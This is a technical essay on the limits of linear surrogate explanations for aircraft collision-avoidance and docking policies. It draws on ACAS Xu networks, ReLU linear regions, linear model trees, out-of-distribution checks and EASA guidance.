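The bound does not apply across a switch of action, because the output jumps there and a jump has no finite curvature. Even if the output instead rose smoothly from 0 to 1 over a band 1 m wide, its curvature would have to reach at least 4 somewhere in the band. For a state 10 m away on the other side, the bound would then be at least ½ · 4 · 10² = 200, which is useless for an output that stays between 0 and 1. Narrowing the band to 10 cm would raise that minimum to 20,000.

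Fitting a surrogate to scores instead of actions usually helps, but scores can also change abruptly. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe an example from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns. The system's score table subtracts a penalty from the score for "clear of conflict" if an advisory is already active and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight paths. Far from the intruder, that score is about zero just outside the penalised band and −15 or lower inside it. If a surrogate is fitted on only one side of the band's edge, its data contain no information about the drop.

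Julian and colleagues ran into this problem when the neural network they trained to reproduce the table blurred the band. They removed the penalty from the training data, trained the network on the rest, and added the penalty back by formula. The fit improved even at close range, away from the worst errors. An analyst who knows where a score jumps can likewise remove the jump before fitting a linear surrogate.

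### An ever stronger climb

For the simple head-on policy, the surrogate's predictions keep growing past the altitude where the policy switches to no advisory. Fitted to altitudes from −50 to 50 m with the signed code, the surrogate predicts 0.0225·h, which gives 4.5 at h = 200 m and 9 at 400 m. The code for a climb is 1, so the prediction at 200 m, taken literally, is a climb four and a half times as strong as any the policy can advise. The policy gives no advisory at either altitude because the aircraft are already far enough apart.

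Every sampled altitude was within 50 m of the intruder, so the sample could not show that the policy stops advising a climb beyond 50 m. A larger sample from the same region would have given the same line. The surrogate fails immediately outside that region. At h = 51 m and t = 20 s, it predicts 1.15, a climb, but the policy no longer advises one.

Part of the error arises because the line has no upper limit, whereas physical controls do. Suppose a docking policy increases a thruster's force by 1 kN for each metre of distance from the berth, up to the thruster's maximum of 100 kN. A line fitted within 100 m of the berth would predict 400 kN at 400 m. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, found the same fault in LIME's local models of an image classifier, which predicted some probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1.

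Cutting the prediction off at the limit corrects the thruster example but not the head-on one, where 4.5 would become 1, which is still a climb. Logistic regression has the same weakness. It keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but if the predicted probability of a climb rises with altitude inside the region, it keeps rising towards 1 above it, where the surrogate has no data.

### A climb towards the intruder

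An error in direction is more dangerous than an error in size. Fitted to altitudes from 0 to 50 m, the surrogate is

predicted code = 1.3125 − 0.0281·t

Altitude has no weight in this surrogate. When the own aircraft is 25 m below the intruder and 10 s remain, the surrogate predicts 1.03, which means climb, but the policy advises a descent.

If the intruder flies level and the own aircraft immediately reaches its advised rate of 5 m/s, a 10-second descent leaves it safely 75 m below the intruder. A 10-second climb takes it through the intruder's altitude after 5 s and leaves it 25 m above, which counts as a collision because the distance is under 50 m.

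The policy is symmetrical, so swapping "above" for "below" swaps climb for descend. The surrogate was fitted without any states below the intruder, and it applies the same weights on both sides. Its agreement with the policy drops from 97% between 0 and 50 m to 25% between −50 and 0 m, and its R² falls from 0.56 to −13.7.

An analyst who knows about the symmetry can repair the surrogate without new data. For a state below the intruder, the analyst looks up the prediction for the mirror-image state above it and reverses the sign, so 1.03 becomes −1.03, a descent. This works only if the policy has the symmetry, and a trained network may lack one that its designers intended. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, computed an exact map of one ACAS Xu network's advisories and found that the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" was not symmetrical, a fault that assuming symmetry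 would hide.

Angles cause a related problem. Bearings of 179° and −179° differ by only two degrees, but a linear surrogate treats them as 358 degrees apart. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, suspect that this artificial jump also makes angles harder for neural networks to learn. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which barely differ between the two bearings, but leave testing this to future work.

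### Neural networks for collision avoidance

Real collision-avoidance systems have many more switches than the head-on policy. The ACAS Xu table has seven state variables, 120 million grid points and a score for each of five advisories. Julian and colleagues first fitted one linear regression to the whole table. Its typical error was 17.9, about equal to the standard deviation of the scores, so it did little better than predicting the average score everywhere. Decision trees of up to 100 MB still chose the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states, compared with 2% for a 2.4 MB neural network.

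That network was slow, so they replaced it with 45 smaller ones, each for one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes a set of 45 such networks as the most widely used reference implementation. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units.

Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, released two open systems inspired by its early versions. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) chooses among nine vertical advisories. Their VCAS networks, trained for intruders in level flight, gave the table's advisory 94.9% of the time.

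All these networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its scores are exactly linear in its inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur give a small example with three units:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

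| Range of x | Units switched on | f(x) | Exact weight on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | ReLU(−x) | x | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | ReLU(x) | −x | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x) | −1 | 0 |

At x = −0.5 the linear surrogate is exact, with a weight of 1. If applied at x = 2, it would predict 2, but the function equals −1 there.

Chu and colleagues prove that the same holds for every ReLU network. The inputs that switch on the same set of units form a convex region with flat sides, and within that region one linear formula gives the network's scores exactly. Their method, OpenBox, finds the formula for a given state by recording which units are on, removing the others and multiplying the remaining weight matrices together, so it needs no sampling or kernel width. In their tests on pictures of clothing, about half the images had exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour because both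 lay in the same region. LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were less similar than OpenBox's throughout.

The exact weights describe the network, not the table it imitates. ACAS Xu's table assigns each state the score of the nearest grid point, so its scores are constant within each cell and its exact local weights are all zero.

### How small the linear pieces are

Exact weights, however, may apply to very few states. Chu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units and found that its training data occupied 266 pieces. For the much larger ACAS Xu networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur examined eight slices in which only the intruder's position varied, while its heading and both aircraft's speeds stayed fixed. Each slice contained between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces, so an average piece covered about 0.003% of its slice.

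According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), the number of pieces in a trained network typically grows polynomially with the number of units, and the degree of the polynomial is the number of inputs. A slice varies only two of the five inputs, so doubling the units would multiply the pieces in a slice by about four and the pieces across all five inputs by about 32. A complete list of the exact weights for every piece would be no easier to read than the network itself.

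In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) found that the density of pieces depended mainly on the number of units in the network. They tested policies for four simulated robots, using networks of 32 to 192 units, and counted every crossing from one piece to another along each policy's path through the state space. Training might be expected to create the smallest pieces where the policy spends most of its time, since small pieces allow fine control, but for one robot it increased the crossings along the final policy's path by only about 50%. The same count would also help explain a policy, because it shows how often the exact weights change during a flight.

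A ReLU network is continuous, so its pieces meet at their edges, and neighbouring pieces can have almost the same weights even when the pieces are small and numerous. In that case, one surrogate fitted across hundreds of pieces describes the network well. If the weights differ more between neighbours, the exact weights at one state may reflect a small local irregularity, and a fit over a wider region describes the network's behaviour better. An analyst can check how much the weights vary by computing them exactly in a sample of nearby pieces.

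Maps of the advisories show that the larger pattern can be irregular. Sotoudeh and Thakur found pockets of strong turns inside areas where the network otherwise advised weak ones, and bands of "weak left" for intruders behind and to the left. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) warns that a finite sample of states can miss such features. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a VCAS network that, after an advisory to climb, reversed to a strengthened descent in a state where this was unsafe. A surrogate fitted to the surrounding states would have no basis for predicting any of these exceptions.

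### Many local models instead of one

A single linear model may fail outside its region, so a linear model tree uses many, each with its own region. The algorithm starts with all the samples in one group and looks for the input and threshold that split it into the two parts that separate linear models fit best. It then splits the resulting groups in the same way until the tree reaches a set number of final groups, called leaves.

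*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* fitted a linear model tree to a policy that docks a vessel from up to 400 m away. The final tree had 681 leaves. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, its mean error on each of the five control outputs was between 7.6% and 9.3% of that output's range. The largest errors usually came early in an episode, when the vessel was far from the harbour. There the tree followed the general course of the policy's commands but added noise. When the tree steered the vessel itself, it failed about 3% more often than the policy.

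The hardest part was getting enough samples from the right places. Stretches of water where the policy is nearly linear need fewer samples than others, but nobody knows in advance where they are. The researchers therefore built a first tree from random states, used it to steer, and collected more samples from the episodes in which it failed. They repeated this ten times and kept the tree from the ninth round. This procedure finds the areas where the tree's errors matter, but each round requires building a new tree from a larger dataset.

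Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, improved the result by restricting the search so that the tree had to split first on the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, then on the nearest obstacle, and only then on velocity. This order resembles the logic of a ship's guidance system.

| Tree | Leaves | Mean errors for the five outputs, % of range |
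|---|---|---|
| First study | 681 | 7.6–9.3 |
| Second study, splits in any order | 467 | 3.8–7.8 |
| Second study, ordered splits | 100 | 1.8–2.7 |
| Second study, ordered splits | 312 | 1.3–2.2 |

The two studies used different data, so the fairest comparison is within the second. There, a tree with ordered splits was more accurate than one with over four times as many leaves. Ordering gives the algorithm fewer options, but it can still improve the tree. The algorithm always takes the split that helps most immediately, so it can miss an excellent split that becomes available only after a mediocre one. A sensible order can make it take the mediocre split first and so reach the better one. Ordering also shortened the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds and removed the need for repeated sampling. Gjærum and colleagues chose the order by judgement, and other orders might work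 as well or better.

The size of an error in one output does not always indicate its effect. Two of the outputs set the angles of thrusters, and a thruster's angle makes no difference when its force is zero. Different combinations of force and angle can also push the vessel in the same direction. The researchers therefore also compared the total forces on the vessel. The tree's forces were similar to the policy's but sometimes changed abruptly when the vessel's state moved from one leaf to another.

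### Accuracy against readability

A tree is more accurate than a single linear surrogate, but it lacks the short list of weights that made the linear surrogate attractive. With eight inputs, a constant and five outputs, each leaf holds 45 numbers, so the 100-leaf tree has 4,500 and the 312-leaf tree has 14,040, not counting the thresholds. Going from 100 to 312 leaves reduces the errors by about half a percentage point.

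Gjærum and colleagues argue that only accuracy should determine the choice of tree, since all of theirs are too big to read as a whole. That is reasonable for a tree that runs beside the policy and displays one leaf at a time, but size still matters to someone watching the display. More leaves generally mean smaller regions, so the weights change more often and each set applies to fewer states. For ship's officers, the researchers simplified the display instead of the tree by combining the inputs into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading.

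The weights in a leaf also leave out part of the explanation. A five-leaf tree can reproduce the simple head-on policy almost perfectly:

| Leaf | Output |
|---|---|
| t of 30 s or more | 0 |
| t under 30 s, h below −50 m | 0 |
| t under 30 s, h from −50 to 0 m | −1 |
| t under 30 s, h from 0 to 50 m | +1 |
| t under 30 s, h above 50 m | 0 |

Every leaf is a constant, so every weight is zero. The docking studies calculate importance by multiplying each weight by its input's value, so every importance here is also zero, even though altitude and time completely determine the advisory through the splits. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations ignore the splits, and that a constant leaf therefore has no explanation. They are cautious about including the path to the leaf in an explanation, because a tree can contain splits that are irrelevant to the decision. But for a policy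 with abrupt switches, an explanation without the thresholds would omit most of what the policy does.

### Trees of future actions

A surrogate can also avoid extrapolation by covering only the states that can follow from the present one. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, simulate the policy many times from the current state and group the results into a tree of actions. Each branch is a possible sequence of future actions, and each node shows the probability of reaching it. If the real situation doesn't match any simulated state, the original policy chooses, but only from the actions in the tree at that point.

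In a simulated task of choosing the order in which cities receive vaccines, the tree scored 1.6% worse than the original policy, and a linear model from LIME scored 23.0% worse. The comparison favours the tree, because the original policy still chose between the tree's branches, while the linear model was used on its own. The two surrogates also have different purposes, since the tree shows the policy's likely next actions and a linear surrogate shows which inputs affect the present choice.

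### Warning that a state is outside the region

An analyst who keeps using a linear surrogate should at least know when it no longer applies. The simplest check is to record the lowest and highest sampled values of each input and flag any new state that falls outside one of these ranges. This would have caught both failures of the head-on surrogates, since 200 m is outside the range from −50 to 50 m, and −25 m is outside the range from 0 to 50 m.

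Checking inputs separately misses impossible combinations. Suppose the sample has times from 0 to 40 s and closing speeds from 200 to 400 m/s, so that the range between the aircraft runs from 0 to 16,000 m. A state with 5 s left and a range of 12,000 m passes the check on both inputs, although it implies a closing speed of 2,400 m/s. The Mahalanobis distance D detects it by taking the correlation into account:

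D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average sampled state and S is the covariance matrix of the inputs. D is roughly how many standard deviations a state is from the centre. For this state D is 8.0, while no state in the sample can exceed 3.5, so an analyst could set the warning at 3.5.

This distance doesn't reveal a gap in the middle of the sample. If the analyst sampled altitudes from −50 to −25 m and from 25 to 50 m, a state at h = 0 would be at the centre, so D would be zero even though the nearest sample is 25 m away. Measuring the distance to the nearest sampled state solves this, provided the analyst first scales the inputs so that metres and seconds are comparable.

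With the exact weights of a ReLU network, the analyst can check exactly whether they apply to a new state. They do if the new state activates the same units as the explained state. Otherwise, the analyst recomputes them.

When the policy runs alongside the surrogate, comparing their outputs gives a more direct warning. In the first docking study, the tree and the policy differed most in episodes where the policy failed to dock. The researchers did not establish why. The tree may have had too few samples or leaves there, or the policy may never have learned a proper strategy for those starting positions. The researchers suggest alerting a human overseer when the difference is large, and any of these causes would justify an alert.

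Comparing the surrogate's output with the policy's is not enough, because a surrogate can be right by chance outside the region where it was fitted. At h = −25 m and t = 35 s, the surrogate fitted above the intruder predicts 0.33, which rounds to no advisory, and the policy also gives none. With 10 s left, the same surrogate would advise a climb towards the intruder, but the matching outputs at 35 s don't reveal this. A range check gives a warning here because the state is outside the fitted region. A state inside the region can still have a large error, which only the comparison reveals. Both checks take little computation, so they can be run together.

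Christensen and colleagues use a stricter check for the networks in HCAS and VCAS. They compare the networks with the original tables at every grid point and store each state where a network gives the wrong advisory, along with the correct advisory. In flight, the system searches this list before it uses a network. The networks were right at 99.65% of grid points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS, and the lists took up 1.5 MiB and 221 MiB, respectively. This method guarantees that the system matches the tables only at the grid points, so the system rounds every other state to the nearest grid point.

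An analyst could keep a similar list of the states where a surrogate and a policy choose different actions. This would work for an accurate surrogate, but the signed fit to altitudes within 50 m disagrees with the head-on policy in 47% of states, so its list would cover almost half the region. The list would also check only the surrogate's actions, not its weights. When any of these checks gives a warning, fitting a new surrogate around the current state is usually better than correcting the old one's prediction. For example, a new fit around h = 200 m correctly predicts no advisory.

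## Using the weights to check a policy

The simple head-on policy ignores vertical rate, which is a serious defect. Suppose the own aircraft is 150 m below a level intruder and climbing at 5 m/s, with 30 s left. If it keeps climbing, the two will meet at the same altitude. The policy makes one decision a second and does nothing until the altitude difference is under 50 m, when only 9 s remain. The model in *Policy Validation* limits vertical acceleration to 1 m/s², so the aircraft needs 10 s to turn its climb into a 5 m/s descent. Without random accelerations, it ends up about 40 m below the intruder, which counts as a collision. If it had started to descend with 20 s left and kept descending, it would have passed 150 m below.

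The textbook computes the probability of a collision from each starting state. When the own aircraft is climbing at 5 m/s and more than 20 s remain, the simple policy is much riskier than the optimal one. The textbook says the intruder is below the own aircraft in these cases. This seems inconsistent with its definition of h, because a climbing aircraft approaches traffic above it.

### What a zero weight reveals

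A reviewer who didn't know the rule could find this defect with a linear surrogate. We add vertical rate to the signed fit, drawing it uniformly from −10 to 10 m/s, independently of h and t. With altitudes within 50 m of the intruder, the weights on h and t stay at 0.0225 and 0, and the weight on vertical rate is zero. A fit to 1,000 random states will not give exactly zero for vertical rate. The standard error of that weight is about 0.003 per m/s, so a result between −0.006 and +0.006 is consistent with zero.

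The zero weight on vertical rate is a useful warning, because a pilot would expect a climbing aircraft and a descending one to need different advice. But time, t, also has a weight of zero, even though the policy uses it. The surrogate alone isn't enough to tell which of the two inputs the policy ignores.

Fitting the surrogate to recorded flights could hide the defect completely. In those flights, the policy's own advisories make vertical rate correlate with the next advisory, so the surrogate can give vertical rate a positive weight. That sign looks sensible, so a reviewer might see no reason to investigate.

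### A review sequence

A reviewer can use weights to decide what to test:

1. Fit surrogates in several regions, varying the inputs independently where the resulting states are possible.
2. Compare the signs and sizes of the weights with physics.
3. Test suspicious zeros and signs by changing the input and querying the policy.
4. Simulate whole encounters to measure the harm.

The regions should separate states in which an input might have opposite effects. For example, time has opposite effects above and below the intruder. Vertical rate still has a weight of zero in both halves.

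A reviewer can use physics to estimate the size of a weight as well as its sign. If the intruder is level and the own aircraft keeps its vertical rate, the altitude difference when they meet will be h plus the vertical rate multiplied by t. With 20 s left, each 1 m/s of climb adds 20 m to this difference. Suppose a policy bases its advisory on the projected difference, and the reviewer fits a surrogate at t = 20 s, drawing h and vertical rate from independent normal distributions. The weight on vertical rate will then be 20 times the weight on h, with the same sign. A good policy may depart from this ratio because it allows for later manoeuvres, but a weight of zero needs an explanation.

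If changing one input changes the advisory, the policy must use that input. Proving that a policy ignores an input is harder, because the input might affect the advisory only in states the reviewer didn't try. If the reviewer changes the vertical rate in 3,000 states drawn at random from a region and the advisory never changes, they can be 95% confident that such changes matter in at most about 0.1% of that region. Developers can also build a system so that explanations based on perturbing its inputs make it look harmless.

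A random sample may miss the states that matter most, so the reviewer should also choose some where the right advisory clearly depends on the input. At h = −100 m and t = 20 s, a level aircraft is safe, but one climbing at 5 m/s is on course for a collision.

| Weight in the surrogate | Test on the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| t: zero within 50 m of the intruder | At h = 30 m, raise t from 20 to 35 s | The climb advisory ends, so the policy uses time |
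| Vertical rate: zero in every region | At h = −100 m and t = 20 s, raise it from 0 to 5 m/s | No advisory in either state, although the second leads to a collision |
| h: negative from 0 to 100 m | At t = 20 s, raise h from 30 to 80 m | The climb advisory ends because the aircraft are far enough apart, so the sign is reasonable |
| Previous advisory: zero in every region | At h = 30 m and t = 20 s, change it from none to descend | The policy advises a climb both times |

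The simple policy ignores both the previous advisory and the vertical rate, but ignoring the vertical rate is more serious. It leads to collisions, which carry a penalty of 1 in the textbook's problem, while ignoring the previous advisory may lead to unnecessary changes of advisory, which carry a penalty of 0.01. Both inputs have a weight of zero, so the reviewer has to simulate encounters to find out which omission matters more.

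Simulations have their own uncertainty. The optimal policy's three collisions in 10,000 encounters give an estimated probability of 0.0003, but the textbook's 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.00064. The reviewer should also vary the simulator's assumptions, because the textbook's optimal policy assumes a vertical acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and performs poorly in some states if the real limit is 0.25 m/s².

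### Three studies of aviation policies

Researchers have used parts of this sequence on more realistic policies. Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, explained policies that keep aircraft apart on fixed routes. Every 12 s, such a policy tells each aircraft to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. To explain a decision, they drew 1,000 variations of the state s₀ and chose the weights g that minimise the average of

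(π(a | s) − π(a | s₀) − gᵀ(s − s₀))²

The linear surrogate is local and must match the policy exactly at s₀. Only the position and speed of each aircraft were varied. Every aircraft stayed on its route, and none of the relevant aircraft was allowed to pass an intersection.

Guo and colleagues examined an aircraft flying between two others on the same route, in a traffic situation with 27 aircraft. Moving it closer to the aircraft behind made the policy more likely to speed it up, and moving it closer to the aircraft ahead made the policy more likely to slow it down. In both cases, the signs of the weights agree with physics. The aircraft ahead was the closest, but its weights were fairly small. Guo and colleagues suggest this was because the middle aircraft was slower than all its neighbours, so the traffic behind it was the greater threat.

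Interpreting the weights required a map, because a positive weight on another aircraft's longitude means little until the reader knows whether that aircraft is ahead or behind. The map also showed that in three of four pairs of aircraft approaching the same intersection, the nearer one sped up while the other held its speed or slowed down. In the fourth pair, both sped up. The weights showed that two other aircraft strongly influenced one of these decisions, which may be why. These patterns come from a few aircraft in one situation, so a reviewer would want to test them in many more situations.

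De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, studied a controller that moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder of a simulated Cessna Citation and keeps learning as it flies. They had it follow changing pitch rates close to a stall, and changing roll rates while the aircraft flew with a sideslip of 13 degrees. They began by computing Shapley values rather than fitting a linear surrogate. Each input's Shapley values lay almost on a straight line when plotted against the input, so they used the slopes as the weights of a linear controller.

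Most of the weights' signs made physical sense. For example, when the nose rose faster, the controller moved the elevator to push it down. One sign suggested a possible defect, because faster yaw made the controller move the rudder in the direction that increases yaw. The controller's reward did not include yaw rate, and the yaw rate grew slowly in the recorded flight. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen warn that this could eventually cause problems in flights with sideslip, but they did not isolate the cause.

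They also found that the reference sideslip, the angle the controller was supposed to hold, had a Shapley value of zero. They suggest that the controller had learned to hold the angle without using this input. But the reference stayed at 13 degrees throughout, and an input that never varies gets a Shapley value of zero whether or not the controller uses it. They could have settled the question by changing the reference to 10 degrees and checking whether the controls moved.

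One way to check the weights is to compare the linear controller's commands with the recorded ones. In a flight-control study, the two agreed closely for the ailerons and rudder but not for the elevator. In one pitch test, the recorded commands included an oscillation that the linear controller missed completely. The study attributed the errors to continued learning by the original controller, whose parameters changed by less than 10% during the period analysed. Dividing the period into shorter segments, each with its own weights, improved the match and also revealed slightly curved responses during recovery from a stall.

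In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted their policies' actions directly, without a surrogate. They trained four policies, each with different controls, to guide drones up or down through layers of city traffic. The plots show the average action for each combination of the time until another drone's closest approach and the predicted horizontal distance at that moment.

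For the policy that could change only its vertical speed, the plot has a sharp line at 50 m, the distance below which the researchers count a conflict. The policies that could also change horizontal speed or heading show no such line, and they began to manoeuvre before any conflict. A weight on distance could show that distance mattered, but not whether a policy switched behaviour at 50 m.

Groot and colleagues plotted absolute values for changes of heading and horizontal speed, because positive and negative changes were about equally common and would have averaged to nearly zero. A linear surrogate fitted to the signed changes could miss the effect of distance for the same reason. The policies received information on up to five nearby drones, but a plot can show only two inputs, so these plots average over everything except the time and distance for the first drone.

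### One decision and a whole encounter

The weights for one decision can't explain an encounter, because the result depends on many decisions and each one affects the states that follow. In the encounter that began this section, the policy gives its first advisory with 9 s left. The advisory is to descend, which is the right direction, and a surrogate fitted to nearby states would have sensible weights. The collision happens because the policy gave no advisory during the previous 21 s. For most of the decisions in that period, a surrogate fitted to a small region would have only zero weights.

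Correcting a single decision may not help either. Suppose a reviewer overrides the policy with 20 s left, commands a descent, and returns control to the policy a second later. The own aircraft's climb slows from 5 to 4 m/s, and the policy again waits until the aircraft are within 50 m. The own aircraft ends up 44 m below the intruder, which is still a collision. It would have passed safely if the reviewer had kept commanding a descent. To explain this encounter, the reviewer has to replay it with different sequences of advisories.

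Groot and colleagues found a similar problem. Two of their four policies made drones climb or descend slowly when no conflict was near. This reduced the number of times per minute that drones came too close, but it also made each manoeuvre longer, so the drones met more conflicts on the way. Each decision to fly slowly looks cautious by itself, and the extra conflicts appear only when the researchers count them over the whole manoeuvre.

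Drones ended up too close together in 0.33% of the conflicts encountered by the policy controlling horizontal speed and heading, compared with 0.15% for a conventional algorithm. The learned policy was still safer per manoeuvre because its early actions prevented many conflicts. A reviewer who explained only its decisions during conflicts would miss how it prevents them, which is its main advantage.

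### Whether weights help people

None of these three studies tested whether pilots, controllers or engineers could predict a policy's actions better after seeing its explanations. The best-known evidence that local weights help people find a fault comes from image classification. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students 10 of its predictions, 2 of which were wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of the images had influenced the predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

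This is a large change, but some of it may have come from taking a second look, since the same students answered both times. The fault was also easy to recognise once the explanation highlighted the snow. It is harder to notice that vertical rate is missing from a list of weights, because the reader has to know that it belongs there.

Fidelity limits how much weights can help people predict a policy. Someone who relied only on the signed surrogate for altitudes within 50 m would predict the head-on policy's advisory correctly in 53% of states. A fair experiment would ask people to predict advisories with and without the weights, and include states where the policy makes a mistake. It should measure correct predictions and detected errors separately from trust, because a good explanation of a bad advisory should reduce trust.

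Time pressure is another difficulty. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on a British research programme, imagines a future trial in which a learned policy recommends instructions to a human controller. It points out that a controller may have only seconds to decide, and that reading explanations takes attention away from the traffic. Controllers need a quick reason in operational language, while engineers need details of the model and regulators need evidence they can compare with established standards. A table of weights in several regions suits an engineer but probably not a controller at work.

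### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on what it expects of explanations in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper distinguishes explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators from those for people who use a system in operation. Explanations used in development should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias and help show that the system has no unintended behaviour. The paper lists local approximation as a possible method for explaining individual outputs, although its examples come mainly from computer vision.

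An explanation for users should be clear and help them judge whether a decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that it could include "the weight given to each factor". A linear surrogate can supply such weights, but they would not meet the requirement by themselves. A pilot who sees a weight of 0.0225 per metre on altitude can't tell whether a climb is appropriate. A more useful explanation would show that the intruder is 30 m below with 20 s left, and that the advisory would end if the separation reached 50 m.

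Other objectives in the paper require evidence that weights cannot provide. A system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its designers guarantee its performance. It should also record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. With that record and a copy of the policy, an investigator could replay the encounter, change one input at a time and fit new surrogates around the decisions that matter. The paper also treats evidence of a system's performance as a precondition for explaining it, so an applicant could not substitute a list of weights for testing.

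EASA's rules are still developing. The agency published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). In June 2026 it published a proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) describes as extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human user may not be present. Consultation on Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026.
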